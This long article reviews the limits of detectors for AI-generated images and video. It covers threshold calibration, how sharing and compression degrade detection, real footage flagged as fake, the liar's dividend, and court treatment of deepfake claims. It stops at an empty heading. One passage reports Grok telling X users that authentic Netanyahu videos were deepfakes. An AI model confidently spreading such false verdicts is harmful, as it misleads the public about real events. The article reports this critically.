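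Other detectors produce usable scores but use a badly placed threshold. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing image detectors, the detector LASTED reaches an AUC of 0.81 on a difficult set of images but catches only 12% of the fakes. It misses the rest because it scores almost every image, real or generated, below the default threshold of 0.5. At the same threshold, another detector, Effort, flags more than half of the real images.

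Detectors based on vision-language models (VLMs) can have the same problem. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced RA-Bench, which pairs 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events with 16,056 fakes. Nine generators made the fakes from each real clip's first frame and a caption. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labeled less than 5% of the fakes and less than 1% of the real clips as fake. But when the prompt also asked for a numerical rating, the ratings ranked fakes above real clips somewhat more often than chance, with an AUC of 0.62.

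The wording of the prompt can also act like a hidden threshold. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, caught 85.2% of the fakes when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 5.5% when it also asked for scores on five aspects of the video.

### What a new threshold can repair

Many detectors output a logit, the logarithm of the odds that a file is fake:

$$f(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)}$$

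A logit of 0 means even odds, so 0 is the usual threshold. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) subtract a constant α from every logit, which has the same effect as moving the threshold to α. They choose the α that minimises errors on 100 labelled images from the test collection and leave the detector unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over 16 image generators, before and after mild JPEG compression at quality 90.

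| Detector | Threshold | Original images | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Default | 70.8% | 63.2% |
| CNNSpot | Recalibrated | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| UFD | Default | 78.4% | 71.7% |
| UFD | Recalibrated | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| LGrad | Default | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| LGrad | Recalibrated | 79.6% | 56.3% |

Under compression, CNNSpot loses almost eight points at the default threshold but less than one with recalibration, so nearly all of the loss came from a shift in its scores. LGrad loses 27 points at the default threshold and still loses 23 with recalibration, which means that its scores for real and fake media mostly merged.

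Yang and colleagues also have a version that needs no labels. It looks for a balance point in the scores and works best when they form two humps, one for real images and one for fakes. It is least dependable where degradation has done the most harm, because the scores there merge into a single hump.

Their derivation assumes that real images keep their scores and that the fakes all shift by about the same amount. Compression can break the first assumption. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), compression with WebP, a common web image format, raised the scores of real images by 0.90 or 1.10 standard deviations, depending on the underlying model, and hardly changed those of fakes. The paper corrects for this by measuring the shift on real images and applying the same correction to every image. This brought the real images back to within 0.20 standard deviations of their original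 scores, but the fakes then scored about one standard deviation too low. The correction replaced false alarms with missed fakes because it did not widen the gap between the two groups.

Recalibration also requires example files with the same processing history as the file being checked. A platform can collect thousands of its own re-encoded uploads, but a fact-checker with a single clip usually doesn't know how many services have processed it, and so can't tell which examples to use.

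### Missed fakes after simulated sharing

RA-Bench-LastMile, which Liang and colleagues published with RA-Bench in August 2026, measures how several kinds of degradation affect the same clips. It contains 150 real clips, covering 41 of RA-Bench's 44 kinds of event, and nine matching fakes for each clip, one per generator. Each real clip goes through the same processing as its fakes.

Liang and colleagues transcoded all the processed versions, compressing the video with the VP9 codec and then again with H.264. The H.264 pass used a CRF of 28, which is stronger compression than any H.264 platform profile in RPG. They then added three changes, first separately and then all together: halving the width and height, reducing the frame rate to 8 frames per second, and placing an invented news badge, about a tenth as wide as the picture, in the upper right corner.

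The table gives averages over five configurations of VLM-based detectors fine-tuned to detect generated video. Four use Skyra-SFT or Skyra-RL, two versions of the same detector, with either a time or a frame number attached to each frame. The fifth is BusterX++. The table also gives the average AUC of seven detectors that aren't built on a VLM. The rates for real clips and one of the rates for fakes are calculated from the individual results.

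| Processing | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | AUC of the seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 27% | 0.514 |
| Transcoding | 29.9% | 21% | 0.485 |
| Transcoding and half resolution | 7.9% | 15% | 0.464 |
| Transcoding and 8 frames per second | 19.8% | 23% | 0.497 |
| Transcoding and news badge | 14.0% | 12% | 0.491 |
| All four | 1.4% | 7% | 0.473 |

After all four changes, the VLM-based detectors label almost every clip real. They flag real clips about five times as often as fakes, so a flag is now weak evidence that a clip is real. The drops in accuracy are far too large to be chance. For Skyra-RL with times attached, balanced accuracy falls by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 3.

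Halving the resolution does the most damage of any single addition. RPG hardly tests downscaling, which may be one reason Skyra-RL looked fairly robust there, losing only 0.06 in AUC to re-encoding. LastMile also counts verdicts, which can shift towards "real" even if the detector ranks the clips as well as before and so keeps its AUC.

The news badge doesn't change the scene, but it cuts the share of fakes caught by more than half. It also cuts false alarms from 21% to 12%, as would happen if all the scores shifted down. Perhaps these models associate a broadcaster's badge with real footage. Reposted news clips often carry such badges, so a fake may have one even if nobody was trying to fool a detector.

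The seven other detectors are close to guessing on the original clips, and some improve after processing. With all four changes, D3's AUC rises from 0.493 to 0.541, and DeCoF, which looks for inconsistencies between frames, rises from 0.599 to 0.623. ForgeLens, the best of the seven on the original clips, falls from 0.616 to 0.356, so it usually ranks real clips as more suspicious than fakes. The improvements are of little practical use because, at a 5% false-positive rate, DeCoF catches 1.2% of the fakes and D3 catches 5.4%, while guessing would catch 5%.

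### Real clips that degradation pushes over the threshold

Camera faults such as grain and autofocus hunting can raise the scores of real clips, as they did in RPG for D3, VideoFACT and SPLIT. According to Liu and colleagues, the faults cause extra false alarms because they disturb the changes between frames and the low-level camera traces that these detectors measure, so the footage resembles generated video on those measures. Such faults are common in phone video, so a person who films a fire at night on a phone may be more likely to be falsely accused than a professional with a better camera.

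A detector can flag real footage even when nothing is wrong with the camera. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, trained small classifiers on the features that several detectors extract from video. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in the benchmark used for training, then applied it to real clips from six public collections. Every classifier flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection. The worst results came from MSR-VTT, a collection of YouTube clips that one benchmark distributes at 3 frames per second and a very small size. A classifier trained on WaveRep's internal features flagged 81% or 100% of these clips, depending on the training benchmark. One trained on the features of ReStraV, a detector that measures how smoothly a video's features change over time, flagged up to 90%.

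To find the cause, Cakiroglu and colleagues processed the same real clips in different ways and kept the thresholds fixed. With ReStraV's features, a plain H.264 re-encoding left the false-positive rate on AIGVDBench's real clips at 5%, but resampling them to 8 frames per second raised it to 72%. With WaveRep's final scores, the codec mattered more, and re-encoding made the detector more accurate. It flagged 24 to 27% of a set of real YouTube clips in an older codec, MPEG-4 Part 2, but at most 6% of the same clips after conversion to H.264.

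Resetting the threshold on real clips from the new collection brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. The share of fakes caught fell from 95% to 93% with WaveRep's scores and from 39% to 22% with ReStraV's features.

New codecs may make false alarms more common. JPEG AI is an image compression standard that uses neural networks to compress and rebuild pictures. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that at the strongest compression it tested, one detector's false-positive rate on ordinary photographs rose from 57% to 99% and its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.59. Rebuilt photographs, like generated pictures, have passed through a neural decoder, which probably explains much of the increase in false positives.

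### Detectors that learn the file format

A detector can also flag real files because it has learned to recognise a file format instead of signs of forgery. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examined detectors trained on GenImage, a popular dataset whose real photographs are JPEGs and whose fakes are uncompressed. When the fakes were compressed, the detectors called many more of them real. Compression also removes generator traces, which could explain that result, so the paper tested the same detectors on real photographs that had never been compressed and had no such traces to lose. The detectors misjudged these photographs more often than compressed copies of them, and their accuracy improved as the compression got stronger.

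*AEROBLADE* (2024) reports an extreme case in DIRE, a detector based on reconstruction error. DIRE's developers had saved each image's error as a picture, using JPEG for real images and the lossless PNG format for fakes. Saving the error pictures of generated images as JPEGs was enough to make the detector classify those images as real.

Such a mismatch can also spoil a test of robustness. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), strong JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector. The real images were already JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs, so compressing them again at first changed the real images less. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set in which all the real images used one JPEG quantisation table and all the fakes another, so a program could separate them from the tables alone. Its detectors then failed on screenshots. The paper notes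 that they may have lost a compression cue they had relied on, or may not work on unfamiliar pictures.

The evidence for video is mixed. For AIGVDBench, Ma and colleagues trained four detectors on real videos in MPEG-4 Part 2 and fakes in H.264, then tested them on real videos in both codecs. A detector that had learned to treat H.264 as a sign of a fake would have flagged the real H.264 videos. All four were at least 99.8% accurate with either codec, although some of their output scores shifted.

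This is good evidence that a codec mismatch doesn't always ruin a video detector. But with accuracy so close to 100%, the fakes must have differed from the real videos in other, easily learned ways, and the codec may have added nothing useful. Harder fakes could give a different result. Cakiroglu and colleagues found false alarms on MPEG-4 clips, which shows that a codec can matter at a fixed threshold.

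Real and generated files also differ in more than codec. An H.264 video labels each frame according to whether the encoder stored it whole or predicted it from other frames. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that counts of these labels alone separated real from generated clips with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.999 in four benchmarks. The real clips were longer and had different frame rates. After the researchers re-encoded every clip with the same settings and counted the same number of frames in each, the AUC was still between 0.61 and 0.63 in three of the four benchmarks, because the encoder chooses frame types according to the content. Most detectors never read these labels, but clip length and frame rate can affect those detectors in other ways.

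Skyra's standard prompt, for example, gives the time of each frame, and Liang and colleagues noticed that the model did unusually well on clips of exactly five seconds. When they had the generator Wan2.2 make clips of about five seconds instead of varying the length, the share of fakes that Skyra-RL caught rose from 38.2% to 97.7%. When they showed the model the same 16 frames with frame numbers instead of times, the advantage for five-second clips nearly vanished, and average balanced accuracy across RA-Bench fell from 69.5% to 54.9%. The model probably learned this shortcut from a dataset released with Skyra, in which an end time of exactly five seconds is correlated with the correct label. The shortcut couldn't have helped much in RPG, where real clips have the same lengths as matching fakes.

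A difference in frame rate between real and generated videos can also inflate a detector's score. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) compared generated videos with real MSR-VTT clips at 3 frames per second, all stored as ordinary 24-frame H.264 files. D3's AUC was about 0.99, but it fell to 0.785 when the generated videos were also reduced to 3 frames per second. STALL's AUC rose after the same change, from between 0.78 and 0.85 to 0.914. GenVideo's test set uses the same 3-frame-per-second real clips, so frame rate may account for much of D3's average AUC of 0.97 on GenVideo.

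### Why most flags can be wrong

Fakes make up a large share of most benchmarks, but they may be rare on a platform or in a news feed. When they are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose 100,000 clips include 1,000 fakes, and a detector has WaveRep's performance on RPG, a true-positive rate of 14.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 141 of the fakes and flags 990 of the 99,000 real clips. Only 141 of its 1,131 flags are right, or about one in eight. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, where π is the share of clips that are fake:

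$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Even a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% would be right in only about 48% of its flags under the same conditions. The next table keeps WaveRep's two rates and varies the share of fakes.

| Fakes among all clips | Flags that are right | Fakes among clips not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.09% |
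| 1% | 12.5% | 0.87% |
| 10% | 61% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 93% | 46% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which stays constant while the share of correct flags changes more than tenfold. The paper suggests checking only at high-stakes points, such as before a large money transfer, because fakes should be more common there and a false alarm may require no more than a phone call. A fact-checker who examines only clips that already look suspicious has a similar advantage. If half of those clips are fake, a flag from this detector is strong evidence of a fake, but the lack of a flag means very little, since 46% of the unflagged clips are also fake.

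Catching more fakes doesn't help if false alarms rise too. At its own threshold, D3 would catch 739 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag about 43,500 real clips, so roughly one in 60 flagged clips would be fake.

These calculations also assume that the false-positive rate stays at 1%. If the codec or frame rate of the real clips raised it to 5%, the detector would flag 4,950 of them. If the detector still caught 141 fakes, only about one flag in 36 would be right.

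## Real footage called fake: audits and cases

In late April and early May 2026, journalists at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs connected with the US-Iran war through five commercial detectors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.33%) were wrong.

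The photographs came from Reuters, the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Google Earth. NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". It also had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok lightly retouch each photograph by improving the lighting and blurring unnecessary parts of the background.

| Detector | Authentic photos flagged | Lightly retouched photos flagged |
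|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

Fifteen photographs are too few for a precise error rate. ScamAI's true false-positive rate on such pictures could be from about 16% to 68%, and even a detector that made no mistakes on these fifteen could have a true rate of up to about 20%. The audit covered only still pictures from a single war, so it gives no error rate for video.

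Hive and Sightengine did best on the authentic photographs but worst on a third set, pictures whose meaning NewsGuard had changed with AI, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship. Sightengine caught only 5 of these 15 fakes, while AI or Not caught all of them. Part of the difference between the detectors may therefore come from where their developers set the threshold.

Three of the companies blamed the files, at least in part. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real picture. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said that false alarms can result from resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, all of which are common in photographs from war zones. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who runs AI or Not, also mentioned low image quality. These explanations fit the way degradation shifts detectors' scores,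 but the companies have an interest in blaming the files, and the audit didn't test their explanations. Testing them would have required running the same photographs at several sizes and levels of compression.

Whether flagging a lightly retouched photograph is a mistake depends on what the detector is supposed to find. AI software had processed those pictures, and its traces can extend beyond the parts it visibly changed. Ng said ScamAI deliberately counts any AI filter as manipulation. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its basic model is designed to detect pictures that are fully generated or heavily edited. Someone who sees only "AI-generated" can't tell which definition the detector uses, and may conclude that the event never happened. Checking with a second detector often doesn't help, because at least one detector disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures.

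### The Netanyahu videos

On March 12, 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video about the war with Iran. A low-resolution freeze-frame from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how people took the six fingers to mean that the video was AI-generated, and therefore that Netanyahu was dead. One post making the claim about the fingers drew nearly five million views, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026).

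The apparent extra finger was part of his palm, which bulged below the little finger and caught the light. Low resolution probably made the mistake easier, though the same illusion can appear in a sharp picture. The fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact soon explained the illusion, but Grok was telling X users that the footage was AI-generated and citing the six fingers as evidence.

That weekend Netanyahu's team released a second video, filmed at the Sataf café in Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up his hands. Viewers went through the frames and noticed that the coffee in the cup didn't move, a pocket seemed to warp and jump, and coffee stains disappeared. Chowdhury attributes such faults to heavy compression, which could well make coffee look frozen, because an encoder may discard small changes on a dark surface. The stains, however, disappeared at a jump cut,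 which is ordinary editing. Grok called this video a deepfake too.

X users also posted a result from Hive, which rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues attribute this error to a filter or light edit that had slightly blurred the background, not to compression. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because Hive didn't answer their questions and flagged only about a quarter of the photographs with similar edits in their own audit. Chopra reports that other detectors gave the opposite result for the same video.

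Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checker BOOM, sent the café video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. WITNESS passed it to three independent expert teams. They checked it for lip-sync editing, face swaps, spectral traces and inconsistent pixels, and examined how Netanyahu's face and eyes moved. None of the teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and the overall verdict was that the video was very likely authentic.

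Some of the experts' tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup. The experts put this down to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and thought a phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the background and smoothed his skin. Heavy compression can hide signs of manipulation, so finding none would be weak evidence on its own. But the natural movement of his face supported the verdict, as did other pictures of the café, which matched the scene in the video.

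Netanyahu then posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors, in which a ring on his finger was visible in some frames and missing from others. Users of Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced system for correcting posts, attached a warning that cited the ring and called the footage fake. Chowdhury thinks the ring almost certainly disappeared because of dropped frames or compression blur. A ring on a moving hand may be only a few pixels wide, so an encoder can easily lose it.

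### Forensic images used against real photographs

In the same month, X users called real war photographs fake, using images that looked like the output of forensic software. On March 9, *The New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after Iran named a new supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed the photograph was fabricated and offered an error level analysis as evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the thread drew more than 600,000 views.

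Error level analysis resaves a picture as a JPEG and maps how much each part changes. An object pasted in from another file may have been compressed differently from its surroundings, and so may change by a different amount. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with parts of the app's interface still visible. The map therefore reflected how the screenshot had been processed and couldn't show whether the original was genuine. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) confirmed that a photojournalist had taken the picture.

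In a case where image quality played no such part, an X user published "heatmaps" that supposedly marked signs of AI in Erfan Kouchari's photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. Two specialists who examined the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani said they didn't look like the output of a real detector, and one thought that AI had generated them. Kouchari posted his originals beside the published versions, which he had edited heavily. Such editing can confuse a detector, but the heatmaps may not have come from one. A second photographer had recorded the same scene from another position seconds later, which is much better evidence than any heatmap.

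### The liar's dividend

People who appear in damaging footage can benefit from this kind of confusion. In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. Such dismissals are easier once the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

A claim that real footage is fake can have little to do with the picture itself. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. anlen (2025) points out in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* that several cameras had recorded the event, in front of a large crowd and with a sign language interpreter, a combination that would have been almost impossible to fake at the time.

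Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) measured the effect with real video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited in German-language online groups, a clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words during a speech. The participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake, and rated the politician and the video on scales from 1 to 7.

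| | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Dade Phelan | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, Robin Comey | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated, Dade Phelan | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, Robin Comey | 3.32 | 4.12 |

On the manipulation scale, 4 meant "undecided". The false claim moved the average viewer of Phelan's clip from undecided towards "manipulated". It moved the average viewer of Comey's clip from leaning towards "real" to undecided.

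The lie raised the leadership rating by 1.22 points overall. Only about 0.20 of that came through a stronger belief that the video was fake, according to the researchers' statistical model. Much of the rest may reflect the harm done by apologising, since an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Every participant read a statement, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of admitting the truth.

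That may explain why earlier experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues gave a different result for video. They compared politicians who called a scandal misinformation with politicians who said nothing. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that the claim cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points when people had read about the scandal, but made no significant difference when they had seen it on video. Participants were also somewhat familiar with half of those videos, which may have made the videos harder to deny. Together, the experiments suggest that a false deepfake claim can work better than an apology, but not that it works better than silence.

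Grohmann and colleagues didn't vary the picture quality, so their results don't show whether falsely calling real footage fake works better when the footage is grainy. That seems likely, because a blurry clip gives viewers less evidence against the claim and more flaws to mistake for signs of AI.

### WITNESS's cases

WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which handled the café video, since March 2023. The Force connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that the analysis gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases, for reasons that included poor media quality and unrepresentative training data. The figure doesn't show how many cases each reason accounts for. It may also be higher than for ordinary footage, because people are more likely to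 ask the Force about files they can't verify themselves.

In some cases, poor quality was clearly the problem. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine. Its quality was too poor for detectors to be useful, and some of the Force's experts refuse to analyse such files. Poor recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela also gave inconclusive results. WITNESS blames low quality, high compression and background music for the result on the Nigerian recording, a leaked conversation between public figures.

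Newer cases had the same problem. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that low resolution prevented a conclusion about a clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky apparently making an obscene gesture at peace talks. Another file, of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor. Many detectors look for altered faces, so even the original footage of the explosion would have given them little to examine.

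Outside rich countries, detectors are often used on poor-quality files of a kind they weren't developed to handle. Some tools couldn't analyse a leaked recording that supposedly featured a former Cambodian prime minister because they didn't support Khmer, and compression and background noise interfered with others. Detectors failed on a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan mainly because their training data contained no radio conversations. For a video of a Ghanaian politician, anlen attributes the uncertain result to both compression and the man's darker skin. The experts had found that popular training sets consist largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label footage of non-white people as fake. When both factors are present, nobody can say how much a cleaner file would have helped.

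Free online detectors have also labeled real material as fake, including an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. In Mexico, journalists tested the original and an altered version of a picture of the then president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, with the drug lord known as El Chapo. One tool labeled the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, identified the altered version with confidence.

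anlen and Wojciak note that it is harder to show that a recording is authentic than to show that it is fake, because one clear trace of manipulation may expose a fake, but the absence of traces in a compressed file proves little. An expert defending a real video therefore needs other evidence, such as a second camera angle or a witness.

In Georgia, the authorities used a video as court evidence against protesters, and a detector wrongly flagged it as AI. Edits caused the error, rather than compression or low resolution. Somebody had blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle to mark an important detail, and the Force's experts recognised both as ordinary editing.

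### Recordings challenged in court

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party who offers a recording in a US court must produce enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party says it is. This standard is easy to meet, and many states have a similar rule. In most recent disputes, judges have considered who could vouch for the recording and where it had been, and have rarely discussed picture quality.

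The Iowa Supreme Court decided one such dispute, *State v. Amyda*, on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of somebody sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video, so they couldn't trace its digital history. The defence argued that AI could have produced it and cited well-known deepfakes, but offered no evidence that anyone had tampered with this recording. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument as speculation and upheld the conviction. Image quality mattered only in letting the woman make out the details she recognised.

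An Ontario judge took the same approach in *R. v. Medow* (2025), where the defence claimed that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. The judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected the claim because nothing supported it. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance for Canadian judges that cites the case. The guidance advises judges neither to accept a "deepfake defence" merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration.

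New York's highest court was much stricter in *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026). A family court had relied on three video clips to find that a mother had failed to protect her children from sexual abuse. The FBI had found the clips on the computer of an unrelated suspect, who said he had hacked into home security cameras. The high court ruled that the family court should not have admitted the clips. Nobody who had made or stored them testified, the full recordings were missing, and about two and a half years had passed before the FBI recovered them.

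According to *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* (Weber, 2026), the majority also reasoned that deepfakes have made matching the room in a video to a real room less convincing. It did not find that the clips were fake. One dissenting judge objected that nobody had raised deepfakes in the family court, and another said the necessary technology wasn't available when the clips were recorded or recovered. If the clips were genuine, the possibility of a deepfake helped keep real evidence out without anyone alleging one at trial.

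Gaps in home security footage raised similar doubts in a federal case, *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*. The missing segments ran from a few seconds to more than 22 minutes, and no witness explained why they were missing. The trial judge admitted the footage anyway, and in July 2026 the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case, though two judges disagreed. A statement in the case argues that advances in AI video are a reason to demand a better explanation of where footage comes from. It distinguishes these gaps from gaps caused by a poor microphone. Many home cameras record only when they sense movement, which would leave gaps like these, but nobody had told the court whether this camera did.

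Courts also have to deal with recordings of screens. In an Iowa case, the prosecution used a police officer's body-camera recording of a shop's surveillance video. The defendant objected that nobody had properly authenticated it, but did not claim it was AI-generated (Iowa Courts, *State of Iowa v. Terence Edward Manning Jr*, 2025). An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in an opinion by Chief Justice Christensen (2025).

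### Proposed changes to US evidence rules

The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules has prepared a rule for deepfakes but is holding it back. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that few courts have faced the problem so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. A majority still favoured a rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

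Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls a recording a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. If they do, the side offering the recording must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

At that second step, a witness who recognises the scene would not ordinarily be enough, according to the committee's draft note, because such a witness could be fooled by a deepfake. That could make a false alarm from a detector costly. Suppose a defendant in a case like *Amyda* had a score of 96.9% from a commercial tool. If the judge accepted the score as evidence of fabrication, the victim's testimony might no longer be sufficient to get a genuine video admitted. (*Amyda* itself fell under Iowa's rules, which the federal draft wouldn't change.)

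The draft doesn't directly address the liar's dividend. The committee's note argues that judges can already control it by excluding general demonstrations of how easy it is to fake evidence and by stopping lawyers from making baseless accusations. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the judge threw out the result.

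Another draft, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, which would probably include a detector's score. The party would have to show that the score came from reliable methods, reliably applied, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. Under the committee's note, judges should consider whether a system has been validated "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". A developer's accuracy figure for clean files would then be weak evidence of reliability if the disputed recording had passed through several messaging apps.

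In May 2026 the committee decided against a new round of public comment on Rule 707 and chose to consult technology experts about both drafts first. It scheduled a symposium for that October on whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. In a forthcoming article, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that the existing rules depend on the questionable assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones, or at least recognise when they can't, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

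## Training on degraded video, declining to answer, and human review

A detector trained on clean files often relies on fine detail that is lost when a video is shared. Developers can reduce this reliance by degrading the training clips, so that training favours differences between real and synthetic video that survive sharing. This can't restore evidence that a file has already lost.

### Training across compression levels

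In *Robust deepfake detection in compressed videos with scalable network strategies*, Perelli, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) tried this on FaceForensics++. They took 100 frames from each training video and added two copies of each frame, taken from versions of the video compressed with H.264 at random CRF values between 15 and 45. One version of their detector also learned to estimate each frame's CRF. The table gives a small network's AUC on single frames for five training methods.

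| Training video | Tested uncompressed | Tested at CRF 23 | Tested at CRF 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed only | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| CRF 23 only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| CRF 40 only | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Uncompressed and CRF 15–45 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| The same, plus estimating the CRF | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The network trained only on uncompressed video was close to guessing at CRF 40. Training only at CRF 40 fixed most of this problem but made the network worse on clean video. The network trained on a mixed range of CRFs did well at every level, and at CRF 40 it beat the one trained only at that level. Training the network to estimate the CRF as well helped a little more, perhaps because it teaches the network to tell signs of compression from signs of forgery.

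Part of the accuracy loss in the first row comes from a misplaced threshold. At CRF 23, that network still had an AUC of 0.82 but classified only 38% of the videos correctly. Because 80% of the test videos were fake, it must have labeled more than half of the fakes as real.

The test fakes were made with the same four manipulation methods as the training fakes, and the researchers compressed each test video only once. WaveRep, which was also trained on video compressed once, failed on longer chains of compression.

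### Imitating a particular platform

Training on a platform's own copies would be more realistic than random compression, but platforms limit automated uploads. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, instead estimate a platform's settings from a few dozen uploads and imitate them on their own computers:

1. Upload a set of videos and download the platform's copies.
2. Read the resolution and frame rate of each copy.
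3. Compress each original with H.264 at that resolution, trying CRF values from 21 to 50, and keep the lowest one that gives a bitrate no higher than the platform's copy.
4. Store the original resolution, the new resolution and the CRF.
5. For any other video, look up the closest original resolution, then compress the video to the matching new resolution at the average CRF recorded for it.

Suppose the platform's copy uses 1.8 megabits per second, and the original uses 2.0 when encoded at CRF 26, 1.9 at 27 and 1.7 at 28 (the numbers are invented). The estimate is 28. In repeated random samples of the uploads, the estimates stabilized with at least 30 videos at a given resolution.

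Montibeller and colleagues tested four networks on FaceForensics++ videos that had been shared on Facebook or YouTube in 2021. Networks trained only on unshared videos missed many more fakes than networks fine-tuned on shared ones, though both groups recognised real videos from Facebook about equally well. Fine-tuning on 280 videos processed to imitate a platform's effects recovered about as much accuracy as fine-tuning on 280 videos actually shared there, except that the imitation helped less with NeuralTextures fakes on YouTube.

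The method also worked on uploads to Bluesky in 2025. Results for Facebook and YouTube that year were less consistent, probably because upload limits meant the estimates used at most 26 videos per resolution.

Matching the bitrate doesn't reproduce everything a platform's encoder does, and the experiments covered only older face manipulations that had been uploaded once. A developer could imitate several platforms in sequence, but the study didn't test this. Liu and colleagues recommend training detectors on video re-encoded by platforms and testing them on an independent collection. That would show whether the gains carry over to fully generated video and to video that has been reposted several times.

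### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

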